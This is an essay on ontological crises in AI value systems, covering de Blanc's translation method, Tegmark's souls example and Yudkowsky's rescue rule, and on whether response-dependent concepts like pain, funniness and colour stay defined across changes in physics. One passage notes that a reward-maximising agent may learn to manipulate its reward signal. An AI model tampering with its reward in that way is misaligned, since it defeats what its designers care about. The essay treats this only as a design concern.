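# Whether value concepts tied to human responses survive changes in physics

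## How can a change in physics leave a goal undefined?

An agent is in an ontological crisis when a change in its picture of the world leaves its goal no longer well defined. The idea belongs to the theory of artificial intelligence, where a designer may have to set a machine's goal long before anyone knows what the machine will learn. People can have the same problem. Someone who lives to please God and then stops believing in God has a goal about something they now believe never existed.

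Philosophers have studied concepts whose application depends on how certain subjects respond to things, with colour as the usual example. Pain, pleasantness, funniness and fairness may be concepts of this sort. If they are, a goal that uses them might still be well defined after a revolution in physics, because people would still laugh and wince whatever matter turned out to be made of. Judging this idea requires first understanding how a change in physics could leave any goal undefined.

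An agent's *ontology* here means the kinds of things that exist according to its model of the world. The ontology of a chess program contains pieces, squares and moves. Researchers usually write the agent's goal as a *utility function*, a rule that gives a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. For each action, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Like any function, a utility function accepts only inputs of the right kind. A rule for scoring chess positions, for example, gives a poker hand no score at all, rather than a low score or zero.

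The term "ontological crisis" comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), whose first example is from physics. An agent that knows only classical mechanics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility function does too. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them. The region is as warm as before, but the agent has no way to work out how much it should value any state.

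An agent that learns its own model runs a similar risk. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designer specifies certain objects, and the agent looks for structures in its learned model that match the specifications. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

### Translating the goal

A designer could avoid this problem by never letting the agent change its ontology, but such an agent would not be very powerful. A designer could also define utility over the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, the reward signal is only a proxy that can fail to match them, and the agent may learn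 to manipulate the signal.

He proposed translating the utility function instead. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old ontology, O₀. Given a map φ from states of the new ontology, O₁, to states of O₀, the agent can score a new state by applying φ and then U. The map is stochastic, so it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

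The work lies in finding φ. De Blanc restricted himself to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs one of a fixed set of actions, the model moves to some state with a certain probability, and that state produces one of a fixed set of sensor signals. A table of transition probabilities for each action x (the matrix Tˣ) and a table of signal probabilities (the matrix A) therefore describe a model completely. He wanted φ to depend on this structure alone and not on the labels of the states, and he wanted two nearly identical models to yield a nearly one-to-one map. So he looked for φ together with a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, such that each model could stand in for the other. Translate a state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly.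 The two models should also agree about what the agent will sense. In symbols, φ and φ⁻¹ should make this sum as small as possible:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution serves as a substitute for another, and it is zero when the two are the same. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, with which the matrices would not multiply; his text gives the terms as they stand here.)

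De Blanc's test case is a corridor. The agent's model has four locations in a row. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four utilities are 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search, which starts from random values and keeps any change that lowers the sum, and took the best of ten runs. The resulting map φ sends the two leftmost new locations to the two leftmost old ones and the two rightmost to the two rightmost. It splits the new middle location almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the second and third old locations. Applying the original utility function U after φ gives the five locations utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would have said.

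This example is easy for the method because the right end produces the same distinctive signal in both models, which helps the search match them, and the goal concerned exactly that spot. If the goal had been the old third location, the same matrix would give utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. Those are usable, but hardly anybody would have picked them out beforehand as what the agent had wanted. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, noted that it would take too much computation for large ontologies, and left continuous models and changes of sensors to others. The search also returns some φ even when the old model was hopelessly wrong. The remaining sum would measure how poor the fit is, but the method doesn't specify when the agent should conclude that its goal has no translation.

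### Souls and particles

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) gave an example of a goal becoming undefined. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but later reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. Tegmark asked, "Now what?" He thought the same could happen to "maximize the meaningfulness of human life", or to any other goal that people set based on their present understanding.

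A function that counts saved souls is technically still defined in a world without souls, but it returns zero whatever the AI does, so it gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that if the AI still assigns a tiny probability to the existence of souls, that possibility may determine most of what it does.

Tegmark extended his argument about souls to words such as "delicious", "beautiful", "comfortable" and "happy". He argued that humans have preferences only because evolution gave them preferences, and that these words come from the same process, so there is no guarantee that a superintelligent AI would find them rigorously definable. A "goodness" function over the whole universe would have to score more than a googolplex of particle arrangements. Most of these contain no stars, planets or people, and no human experience bears on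 how good they are. Some functions of particle arrangements are rigorously defined, such as entropy, the fraction of all matter in the form of one organism, and the computational capacity of the universe. Tegmark concluded that the only currently programmable goals guaranteed to stay well defined as the AI grows more intelligent are those expressed in physical quantities alone. But a universe at maximum entropy would be dead, and he saw no reason to expect that any such goal would preserve humanity.

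Both halves of the claim are open to question. A word with an evolutionary origin can still be definable, and that origin may even show where to look for the definition, namely in the reactions that evolution built. The guarantee for physical quantities is also doubtful, because "particle arrangement" is itself part of an ontology, which a new theory could replace. De Blanc's thermostat had a physical goal, defined in terms of moving atoms, and the new theory left that goal undefined. Yudkowsky has made the same objection to utility functions over states of the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, because the problem returns if that theory is even slightly wrong. Tegmark's guarantee would hold for quantities in the final theory of physics, but he granted that the laws of physics are not yet fully known.

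Olle Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discussed Tegmark's challenge as one of four criticisms of a theory by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to the theory, nearly any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, and an intelligent agent will normally try to keep its goal. Tegmark's example is a problem for the second claim, since an agent can hardly keep a goal that has stopped meaning anything. Häggström judged the criticisms together "far from conclusive", though he thought they gave reason for caution about predictions based on the theory.

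### What people do when physics changes

People's concept of pain has survived several revolutions in physics. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, has suggested an explanation based on the model people use in daily life. This model contains the self, other people and various kinds of dumb matter as basic items, with rough rules for how each behaves. According to Dai, people keep this model when they learn modern physics, and add physics as a tool for the limited circumstances where its formulas give better predictions. They don't rebuild the model out of particles or rewrite their values to fit. Dai thought this rather clever, since nobody then has to decide which patterns of particle movement constitute pain.

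Dai compared people to a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its utility function takes coins and furniture as inputs, so it crashes when a prankster replaces its world model with particle physics. People avoid this crash because they never replace their own world model that way. Dai also doubted an example in the AI Alignment Forum's entry *Ontological crisis*, a believer who loses faith in God. He thought this was at most a mild crisis, because a world of gods, people and matter is much closer to a world of people and matter than to a world of particles.

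On Dai's account, people have only postponed the question. He expected the method to break down in a future where minds can have many copies or merge with one another, and he took seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values into physics exists.

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky proposed that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. Imagine a species that values warmth for its own sake and wants the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Scientists then show that heat is disordered kinetic energy. One member of the species might despair, because there are only particles without temperature, and nerves that misfire when particles strike them. Another might reason that valuable things can have parts, that fast-moving particles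 simply are heat, and that the water in the bath is as warm as ever. The second reaction rescues the utility function, so a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

The rule is a default, and Yudkowsky discussed cases it handles poorly. The species might have valued the "heat" of a fireplace and the "heat" of chili peppers as a single kind of warmth, then learned from physics that they are two different things. Both might inherit the value, or the discovery might change how people feel about one of them, and the rule does not settle which.

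A value that rests on an explicit false theory needs different treatment. Suppose the species had come to believe that heat was good because it was caloric, the fluid once thought to make up heat. It would be silly to value whatever in the new physics most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky advised going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory, and rescuing that feeling. A human who believed in souls could likewise return to whatever made them seem worth saving, but Tegmark's AI could not easily do so, because it has only an instruction about souls and no earlier feeling behind it.

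Yudkowsky did not claim that the rescue is logically required. An agent that stops caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about kinetic energy. He addressed his argument to people who have not yet settled the matter and who would, he thought, find it unreasonable to end up valuing nothing.

### The reply

A bolder answer to Tegmark is that some concepts don't need to be redefined when physics changes, because they never referred to anything that such a change could eliminate.

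1. Whether something is painful, pleasant, funny or fair depends on how certain subjects respond to it.
2. A new physical theory changes the account of what things consist of, and it leaves those responses in place.
3. So the concepts go on applying to the same things as before.
4. So a goal that uses these concepts stays well defined.

None of the writers above states the argument in this form. The first premise comes from the philosophy of response-dependence, and the problem that the conclusion is meant to solve comes from de Blanc and Tegmark. The responses serve as an *anchor*, which keeps a concept applying to the same things while theories change. The signal at the right end of the corridor played a similar role. The reply also resembles AIXI's reward channel, since both use somebody's reactions as a fixed point. But the AI's own inputs are inside the AI, whereas laughter and pain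 are out in the world that its model has to describe. A goal about them can therefore still become undefined if the AI adopts a model in which it no longer finds them. It is also unclear whether an AI could share such concepts in the first place.

The argument gives a definite answer about chili peppers, where Yudkowsky's rule gave none. If "hot" depends on a burning sensation, then peppers and fires are both hot, and discovering that they differ physically doesn't change that. This answer will satisfy anyone who cared about the sensation, but not Yudkowsky's imaginary species, which wanted the world itself to be warm.

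Tegmark held that goals could safely be defined in physical quantities, and that nobody could vouch for words like "delicious". If the reply works, "delicious" is safer than physical quantities, because a dish goes on pleasing the people who eat it under any theory of matter, while a goal about particles stays defined only as long as the theory includes particles. But the reply doesn't address all of Tegmark's worry. His AI lost its goal by learning about human beings and their consciousness, and the reply's second premise is about physics. A science of the mind that changed the account of pain itself would be a different threat. The reply also gives no way to score the vast majority of possible universes, in which nobody exists to respond to anything.

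## What makes a concept depend on responses?

The reply to Tegmark starts from the premise that whether something is painful, pleasant, funny or fair depends on how certain subjects respond to it. Philosophers call such concepts *response-dependent*. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, credits the term to Mark Johnston, who introduced it in 1989 for concepts that show "a conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses" in specified conditions. "Nauseating" is a clear case, because nobody could understand the word without some idea of nausea. "Square" seems different, since a person can learn what it means from a definition and a ruler without thinking about anyone's reactions.

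A precursor of the idea is John Locke's distinction between primary qualities, such as shape, and secondary qualities, such as colour, which he took to be powers in objects to produce sensations in us.

### The basic equation

Philosophers usually follow Crispin Wright in writing the dependence as a *basic equation*:

x is C if and only if subjects S would respond with R to x in conditions K.

For "red", this becomes:

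x is red if and only if x would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

The equation concerns how a tomato would look to people with ordinary eyesight in ordinary light, so the tomato is still red in a dark cupboard or when a colour-blind shopper looks at it.

The word "red" appears on both sides of the equation, which may look circular. Yates thought such circles need not be vicious, since an equation can show a connection between two concepts without reducing one to the other. We can also break the circle by giving a separate name to the sensation people have when they look at ripe tomatoes and using that name on the right-hand side. An equation for "funny" could likewise mention amusement instead of "finding it funny".

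An equation can link a concept to people's responses and still be ridiculous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism* gives the example of an equation on which actions are wrong if and only if they would make J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, snicker early in the morning. Even a true equation doesn't show that the concept depends on responses. Something is square, more or less, if and only if it would look square to normal observers in normal conditions, but this only shows that people are good at seeing squares.

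Wright therefore required the equation to hold *a priori*, meaning that anyone who has the concept can know it by reflection alone. The equation for "red" seems to meet this requirement. The equation for "square" doesn't, because people had to learn from experience that their eyes are reliable about shape. The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) explain why this difference matters. If an equation can be known only from experience, one can conceive of it being false, for instance by conceiving of a thing that is C although the best-placed judges would deny it. Something other than their responses must then decide which things are C.

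We can make any equation a priori by choosing subjects and conditions that guarantee correct judgments. Let S be people who can identify shapes accurately by sight, and let K be conditions that allow people to judge shape correctly by sight. Then "x is square if and only if x would look square to S in K" is a priori, because it amounts to saying that people who judge shape correctly judge it correctly. The same method works for "circular", as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, with perfect circularity trackers as the subjects. It would also work for electric charge, so it can't separate response-dependent concepts from others.

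Wright's remedy was to demand a substantial account of S and K, one that specifies things like lighting, distance and eyesight without mentioning getting the answer right. When Yates specified good light, a plain view and statistically normal observers in the equation for "square", the result might still have been true, but it was no longer a priori.

The same requirement matters for an AI's goal. Suppose a designer defines "funny" as whatever amuses people with a perfect sense of humour. This definition doesn't determine what is funny until the designer describes a perfect sense of humour without using the concept of funniness.

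### Do judgements track the facts or settle them?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. Wright asked the same question about basic equations and called it a question about the "order of determination". He asked whether the judgements of well-placed people track facts that hold anyway or settle what the facts are. The concept depends on the responses only in the second case.

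The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out Wright's test. As above, the equation must be a priori and its conditions must be substantial. The conditions must also not presuppose facts about which things are C. Finally, the only explanation for why the equation meets these requirements should be that the judgements settle which things are C.

Wright described in everyday terms the conditions for judging whether something is red. The surface is in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer is attentive, has normal vision, understands the colour word and has no doubts about any of this. Wright stated these conditions without mentioning the object's colour, and one look is usually enough to judge it. He concluded that judgements made in these conditions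 can settle which things are red.

The simple equation gives the wrong result for a chameleon that is red while it sits in the dark on a green carpet but turns green when someone switches on the light to look at it. The equation implies that the chameleon wasn't red in the dark, because it wouldn't have looked red in good light. Wright responded by moving the conditions to the front: if the conditions obtain, then x is red if and only if the observer judges that it is red. This version avoids the error because it implies nothing about the chameleon's color in the dark. That is a problem for anyone who wants to build a goal from such an equation, because the goal would not score anything that nobody is in a position to judge.

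The viewing conditions for "square" are hard to specify without assuming facts about shape. A square tabletop can look like a trapezium from one side, so an observer has to look from several angles, and the table must keep its shape in the meantime. Wright suggested getting round this by placing several observers around the table at once and taking the majority view. The larger problem is that people don't let looks decide. If a ruler and a protractor show four equal sides and four right angles, the table is square however it looks. Visual judgements track squareness, in that careful looking usually agrees with careful measurement, but Wright called this agreement a "deep fact of experience", so nobody can know it a priori.

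Pain is a more surprising case. It seems a priori that someone who understands the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. The conditions on this claim are substantial and assume nothing about whether she is in pain. Yet Wright took her judgement to detect a pain that is already there, not to determine whether she is in pain, because people can't be wrong about their own pains.

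This result does not rule pain out of the reply to Tegmark, because Wright's test concerns judgements, and pain is a feeling. Wright chose judgements because he thought reactions such as nausea and amusement too crude for subjects like meaning, intention and morality. According to the lecture notes, Johnston raised a dilemma for this choice. If the belief that something is red is to settle what counts as red, the belief must already have a content. But if it has a content, something has already fixed which things would make it true. Wright replies that he was asking only how judgements and colours are related, not trying to build the concept of red out of anything simpler. The dilemma is easier to avoid with feelings, because a person can feel sick without having the concept "nauseating". For pain, pleasantness and amusement, then, the response in the equation should be the feeling.

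### Four roles for a response

A response can be connected with a concept in several ways, and they don't all offer the same protection against new physics.

Pain is itself a response, and it exists only when somebody feels it. A painful thing, such as a dentist's drill, causes that feeling.

On one view, red is a power to cause a certain response in us. Yates described a response-dependent property this way, as the property of having some other property that makes us respond in a characteristic manner. A tomato and a fire engine may have quite different surfaces, but both are red because their surfaces give normal observers the same sensation.

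Something funny seems to merit amusement. A good joke can get no laughs from a tired audience, and employees may laugh at a bad one because their manager told it. The laughter a joke causes is the elicited response, and the amusement it makes fitting is the merited response. Counting laughs measures only the elicited response, but it is hard to explain what "funny" means without mentioning amusement.

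The feeling of heat only helps people pick out something that doesn't depend on that feeling. The standard discussion of this example is Saul Kripke's. People first identified heat by how it feels, and physicists later found that it is the motion of molecules. People used the feeling to fix what the word "heat" refers to, but the feeling doesn't determine which things are hot. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, and people who know this trust the thermometer. Heat would exist even if no creature could feel it.

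The premise fully fits pain and red on the accounts just given, but it fits funny only in part. If a change in physics leaves people's amusement unchanged, the same jokes still make them laugh. But which jokes deserve a laugh also depends on standards, and something other than amusement must fix those standards.

Heat is not a response-dependent concept, since whether a railing is hot doesn't depend on anyone's response to it. The feeling of warmth could still help identify heat after a change in physics. De Blanc's thermostat lost its goal when its new model no longer contained atoms, but if it had aimed at "whatever causes this feeling of warmth", it could have searched the new model for the cause. The search might find two unrelated causes, or nothing that could reasonably be called heat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who defend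 a response-based account of how words get their reference, allow that observers may fail to converge on any single property.

### The missing explanation

Johnston came to reject the view that red is a power to look red, partly because of an argument of his own. People ordinarily explain how things look by their colours. Tomatoes are disposed to look red to normal observers because they are red. Now suppose that "x is red" is equivalent, necessarily and a priori, to "x is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions". Johnston held that swapping equivalent sentences should not turn a true explanation into nonsense. But the swap gives this:

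Tomatoes are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.

Johnston gave up the equivalence because it removes the original explanation, which he thought was essential to the idea of red as something people see. Alexander Miller's *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995) shows how widely the argument applies. Johnston's targets include Euthyphro's view of piety, Wright's account of intentions and John McDowell's view of value, which is modelled on perception. If the argument works against McDowell, it may also work against a similar account of "funny".

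Peter Menzies and Pettit answered that "Why is this tomato disposed to look red?" can mean two things. It may ask what gives the tomato that disposition, and the answer concerns its skin. It may also ask why the tomato looks red on a particular occasion, and the answer can be that it has the disposition and the light is good. They held that the ordinary explanation needs only the second reading, on which the swap does no damage. Johnston replied by insisting on the stronger reading. Yates was satisfied with neither side, because it is unclear whether a disposition can cause its own manifestation. If it can't, the tomato's redness never causes anyone to see red, and we project colours onto things more than we detect them.

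Miller objected that the rule about swapping is plausible only if the two sentences have the same content, and argued that the two sides of a basic equation need not have the same content. Yates replied that a weaker equation probably can't be a priori. Bradley (2011), in *Functionalist response-dependence avoids missing explanations*, accepted that Johnston had refuted the usual formulation and proposed a better one. He compared the change to the move from behaviourism, which equates a mental state with a tendency to behave in certain ways, to functionalism, which defines the state by its causal role.

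The objection may be weaker for value concepts. The lecture notes point out that "she was nauseated by it because it was nauseating" never gave a real causal explanation, so the swap has no explanation to destroy. The notes express doubt that any philosophically interesting concepts are like this, but pleasantness looks like a good candidate. "The bath pleased him because it was pleasant" is about as empty as the sentence about nausea. Watkins and Shelley (2012) suggest in *Response-Dependence about Aesthetic Value* that response-dependent accounts of aesthetic value are popular partly because of a belief that objections from other areas have less force there.

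"They laughed because it was funny" is harder to dismiss because it can be informative, since it rules out laughter from nerves or politeness. Perhaps it does so by adding that the joke deserved the laugh, without naming a further cause, but that interpretation puts more weight on merit and less on the laughter.

Johnston's argument concerns what people can know from the concept of redness alone. Even if it succeeds, redness might turn out to be a power to look red, much as water turned out to be H₂O. Responses would then still decide which things are red, but a designer who relied on this would be relying on a discovery that later evidence could overturn.

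### Are all basic concepts response-dependent?

*Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit 2005) offers a different way to save the ordinary explanation. It suggests that "red" may refer to a physical property, such as a pattern of reflected light, because that property causes the appearances from which people learn the word. On this view, "tomatoes look red because they are red" is an ordinary statement of cause and effect.

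According to Pettit, the equation remains a priori because of how speakers correct one another. They intend to talk about the same property. When they disagree, they look for something that is distorting somebody's view, such as tinted glass, and discount what was seen through it. Normal conditions are those in which nothing prevents this kind of agreement. Anyone who understands the practice can know that red things are those that would look red in normal conditions.

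Pettit extended this account beyond colour to all basic concepts, which people learn from examples without a prior definition and use to define their other concepts. If he is right, "square" is response-dependent too, and even a term from physics such as "atom" ultimately depends on responses. This threatens the reply to Tegmark, which relied on response-dependence to protect "funny", but not "atom", from changes in physics. Some terms in physics, such as "caloric", have failed when theories changed, and Pettit's kind of response-dependence didn't prevent this.

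The solution is to distinguish what fixes a word's reference from what constitutes the property it refers to. A parent who points at a baby and says "Ann" fixes what the name refers to, but the pointing is not part of Ann. Similarly, the look of tomatoes may explain why "red" refers to a certain kind of surface without being part of what that surface is. Pettit accepts that responses may only fix reference. As Yates observes, Pettit's theory leaves open whether "red" refers to a power to cause sensations or to the physical property that causes them. The reply needs properties that consist in a relation to responses, but Pettit's thesis can be true of every basic concept even if only some of the corresponding properties are of that kind.

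This rescue makes premise 1 harder to establish. An a priori link between "funny" and amusement is no longer enough, because on Pettit's account "red" would be linked a priori to a response even if it referred to a pattern of reflected light. Pettit also recommends his account to people who want to preserve common sense, and thinks the view that properties are powers to cause responses is better suited to people who are ready to revise common sense. Defenders of the premise can still say that "nauseating" fits the power view, and that "pleasant" is closer to "nauseating" than to "red".

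Ralph Wedgwood argues that the definitions of Johnston, Pettit and Wright all miss what people mean when they call colours, flavours and values less objective than shape, mass and motion. His alternative uses Kit Fine's notion of essence, which covers what a thing is rather than everything necessarily true of it. In Fine's example, necessarily, if Socrates exists, he belongs to the set whose only member is Socrates, but belonging to it is no part of what it is to be Socrates. A basic equation could likewise be necessary, and even a priori, without revealing the nature of the property. On this approach, the first premise of the reply to Tegmark should be that a relation to amusement is part of what it is to be funny, as a relation to nausea is part of what it is to be nauseating.

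## Why might such concepts survive new physics, and did colour?

The reply to Tegmark relies on its second premise, that a new physical theory leaves people's responses in place. A short formula shows how much would follow from it. Let p be a physical state of the world, r(p) the responses people have in that state, and v a rule that gives each pattern of responses a number. A goal depends on responses in the required sense if its value V depends on p only through r:

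V(p) = v(r(p))

Two states that produce the same responses then get the same value, however much they differ physically.

Suppose a new theory describes the world in states q instead of states p. A goal defined directly on p has no value for any q until somebody translates the whole old ontology into the new one, for instance with de Blanc's map φ. A goal of the form v(r(p)) needs only a new function r′, which gives people's responses in each state q. The rule v can stay the same because its inputs are responses, which haven't changed, so the translated goal is v(r′(q)). If a designer does use a map φ, some mistakes in it are harmless, because sending q to the wrong old state doesn't matter if people would respond to that state as they would to the right one.

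De Blanc's corridor example shows the difference. The goal of standing at the right end can be defined entirely by the signal the agent sees, with the right-end signal worth 1 and any other signal worth 0. The new model already gives the signal for each location, so the same rule picks out the right end without a search for φ. The goal of standing at the old third location, which φ translated unconvincingly, can't be defined by signals because the second and third locations produced the same one.

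### Two conditions

The argument works only if the new theory reproduces the old responses, a condition scientists impose anyway. Arbital's entry on rescuing the utility function starts from the rule of "saving the phenomena", by which a new theory has to account for what people have already observed. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set. If a theory of light implied that ripe tomatoes and grass look alike to people with normal eyesight, physicists would reject it. The rule covers only past observations, so a new theory may predict surprising responses in situations nobody has yet been in.

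The other condition is that r must be definable in the new theory, and no rule of science guarantees this. A theory of particles could predict every movement of a laughing face without containing the concept of amusement, and someone would still have to say which arrangements of particles count as amusement. Arbital points out that the gap between mind and brain is larger than the gap between heat and vibration, so people may have to value happiness for a long time before they know which physical processes it consists of.

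*Which values are stable under ontology*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, shows why this condition matters. One participant, Thane Ruthenis, claimed that real values always survive a change of ontology, since people still valued people after learning that they are made of atoms. Another replied with the example of a robot that cares only about experiences and then learns that its universe contains none. Its rule v is intact, but r′ never returns anything for v to score. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would be worthless to such a robot and saw no problem in that. A third participant argued that happiness is an "honest ingredient" in useful models of human beings, so anyone who declares it unreal has merely chosen a model that leaves it out. If that is right, an AI's designers could help to meet the second condition by requiring the AI to keep a model that includes people's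 responses.

Physical goals may also be easier to translate than the formula suggests. Colthurst (2013), replying to de Blanc, argued that the evidence for a new theory nearly always suggests how to map the old one onto it. Special relativity limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also explained how to combine velocities and how accelerations change them, so a goal about velocity could be translated. Colthurst worried more that the translated utility function, though well defined, may not be what the agent really wants. A goal tied to responses is somewhat protected against this problem, because people can check a proposed r′ by looking, tasting or laughing.

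### Different lights, one colour

Many physically different things can produce the same colour response. Colour vision depends on three types of light-absorbing cell in the retina, the long-wave (L), middle-wave (M) and short-wave (S) cones. In Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), John Mollon, an expert on visual perception, explains that their sensitivities peak in the yellow-green, green and violet parts of the spectrum respectively, and that their ranges overlap.

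For a simplified model, divide the spectrum into four bands, from short wavelengths to long, and give the cones these sensitivities:

| Cone | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To find a cone's response, multiply the amount of light in each band by the cone's sensitivity to that band and add up the products. A light with the spectrum (3, 2, 4, 1) gives:

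L = 0×3 + 1×2 + 2×4 + 1×1 = 11
M = 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×4 + 0×1 = 8
S = 1×3 + 1×2 + 0×4 + 0×1 = 5

A light with the spectrum (2, 3, 2, 4) also gives 11, 8 and 5. The eye detects colour only through its cones, so the two lights look the same colour in the same surroundings.

Many other lights match them. Going from the first light to the second takes 1 from band 1, adds 1 to band 2, takes 2 from band 3 and adds 3 to band 4, and these changes cancel out for every type of cone. Making the same changes again gives (1, 4, 0, 7). This light has nothing in band 3, where the first light was strongest, but its cone responses are still (11, 8, 5). Adding 1 to band 2 of the first light instead gives (3, 3, 4, 1), with responses of (12, 10, 6). That light is physically much closer to the first than (1, 4, 0, 7) is, but it has a different colour, so grouping lights by colour does not group them by physical similarity.

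Colour scientists call such lights metamers. *An Acousto-Optic Colorimeter* (2026) describes them as spectra that differ in composition but have the same calculated colour for a specified observer. Every screen and printer depends on them, as Fong, Doyle and colleagues note in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025). A television shows the colour of a lemon by producing a different mixture of light that affects the cones in the same way as the light from the lemon.

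Whether two lights with different spectra match depends on the observer. If somebody's M cones also had a sensitivity of 1 to band 4, their M responses to the first two lights would be 9 and 12, and the lights would no longer match for that person. *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics* (2026) proposes measuring how far each person departs from the average by using pairs of lights that match for the standard observer but look as different as possible to real people.

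A goal of keeping a lamp at the colour (11, 8, 5) has the form v(r(p)). Here r is calculated from a table of sensitivities to bands of wavelength, so a theory without wavelengths would make the table useless. Colour scientists could make a new one by asking people which lights match, much as they made the existing tables from matching experiments that began in the 1920s. A learner that sorted lights only by their physical similarity would not arrive at the classes of lights that people judge to match.

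A concept can also be tied to an instrument's reading. A light meter behind a filter that passes only band 3 would give the same reading under any new theory of light, just as people would still see the lamp's colour, so a goal about the reading would survive. But a designer who wanted a certain amount of light, and used the reading as a sign of it, would have to ask whether the reading still indicated the same thing. That question doesn't arise if people care about the response itself, as they may with colour and perhaps with amusement.

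### From Galileo to photoreceptors

The concept of colour has been through several revolutions in physics, so it can test the argument. The test has three parts: whether people kept the word, whether they kept applying it to the same things, and whether they kept the same beliefs about what colour is.

Late medieval philosophers thought that colours were in the world much as people see them. According to Mazviita Chirimuuta's history, summarised by Adams and Hansen in *The Myth of the Common Sense Conception of Color*, the scholastics held that a sense organ takes on the form of the object it perceives, so the red of an apple belongs first to the apple. Galileo denied this and held that tastes, odours and colours "reside in consciousness" (quoted by Pautz in *How Does Colour Experience Represent the World?*). Locke then described colours as powers to produce sensations.

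Isaac Newton used prisms to split sunlight into rays that bend by different amounts, and found that each kind of ray keeps its colour through a second prism. In *Opticks* (1704) he wrote that the rays are not coloured and only have a power to stir up sensations of colour. He also gave an early report of metamers, noting that a mixture of rays can look the same as a single kind. In 1861 James Clerk Maxwell showed an audience at the Royal Institution superimposed red, green and blue images that together looked like a full-colour picture. Physicists meanwhile went from thinking of light as particles to thinking of it as waves in a medium, then electromagnetic waves, then quanta.

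People went on applying the colour words to the same things throughout these changes in theory. This is better evidence that the colour concepts survived than the survival of the word "red", since physicists also kept the word "atom" after they learned to split atoms. Blood was red and snow was white under each of these theories, and nobody proposed to reclassify them because of a discovery about light. The formula predicts this, because each theory of light had to account for the colours people already saw, so the responses were the same under each.

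The second condition was harder to meet. Newton could not have defined the sensation of red in terms of rays or nerves. Scientists can now measure cone responses, but these are only an early stage in producing the sensation. People identified the response by having it and by asking one another what they saw. They kept applying colour words for about three centuries while physics had no definition of r, which suggests that people who share a response can do without a definition of it. An AI that lacked the response could not identify it from its own experience.

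### What people took colour to be

Philosophers dispute whether the concept of colour itself survived, and the answer depends on what people meant by colour words before Galileo.

Dispositionalists think colours are powers to cause certain experiences in certain observers, as the basic equation for "red" suggests. On their view, the new physics did not change the ordinary concept. William Kneale, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in 1951 that Locke had given the facts correctly without realising that he was only analysing the way the plain man uses colour words. If Kneale was right, colour clearly supports the reply to Tegmark, because the concept always depended on responses and stayed the same when physics changed.

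The usual objection to dispositionalism is that colours don't look like dispositions. Johnston compared the colour of an ordinary object with the swirling colours on the back of a compact disc. The disc's colours shift as the viewer moves, so they look dependent on the light and the viewer. A canary's yellow doesn't shift, and it looks like a feature of the bird. Allen (2011), in *Colour Relationalism, Contextualism, and Self-Locating Contents*, counts this mismatch against the theory but doesn't think it is enough to refute it. The theory also risks a regress. If seeing a ball as red means seeing it as disposed to look red, then it means seeing it as disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on. A dispositionalist can avoid this by denying that experience presents colours as dispositions, but then colours are not quite what they seem.

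Before Johnston gave up the dispositional view, he assessed it against five beliefs that he thought everybody gets from seeing colours and knowing the words for them. For canary yellow, the beliefs are that some of the things people take to be yellow are yellow; that their being yellow sometimes explains why they look yellow; that yellow has a fixed place among the other shades; that people can know a thing is yellow by looking; and that seeing yellow reveals its whole nature. He concluded that no defensible theory keeps all five and that the dispositional theory keeps the most, so on his account the concept survived but lost at least one of these beliefs.

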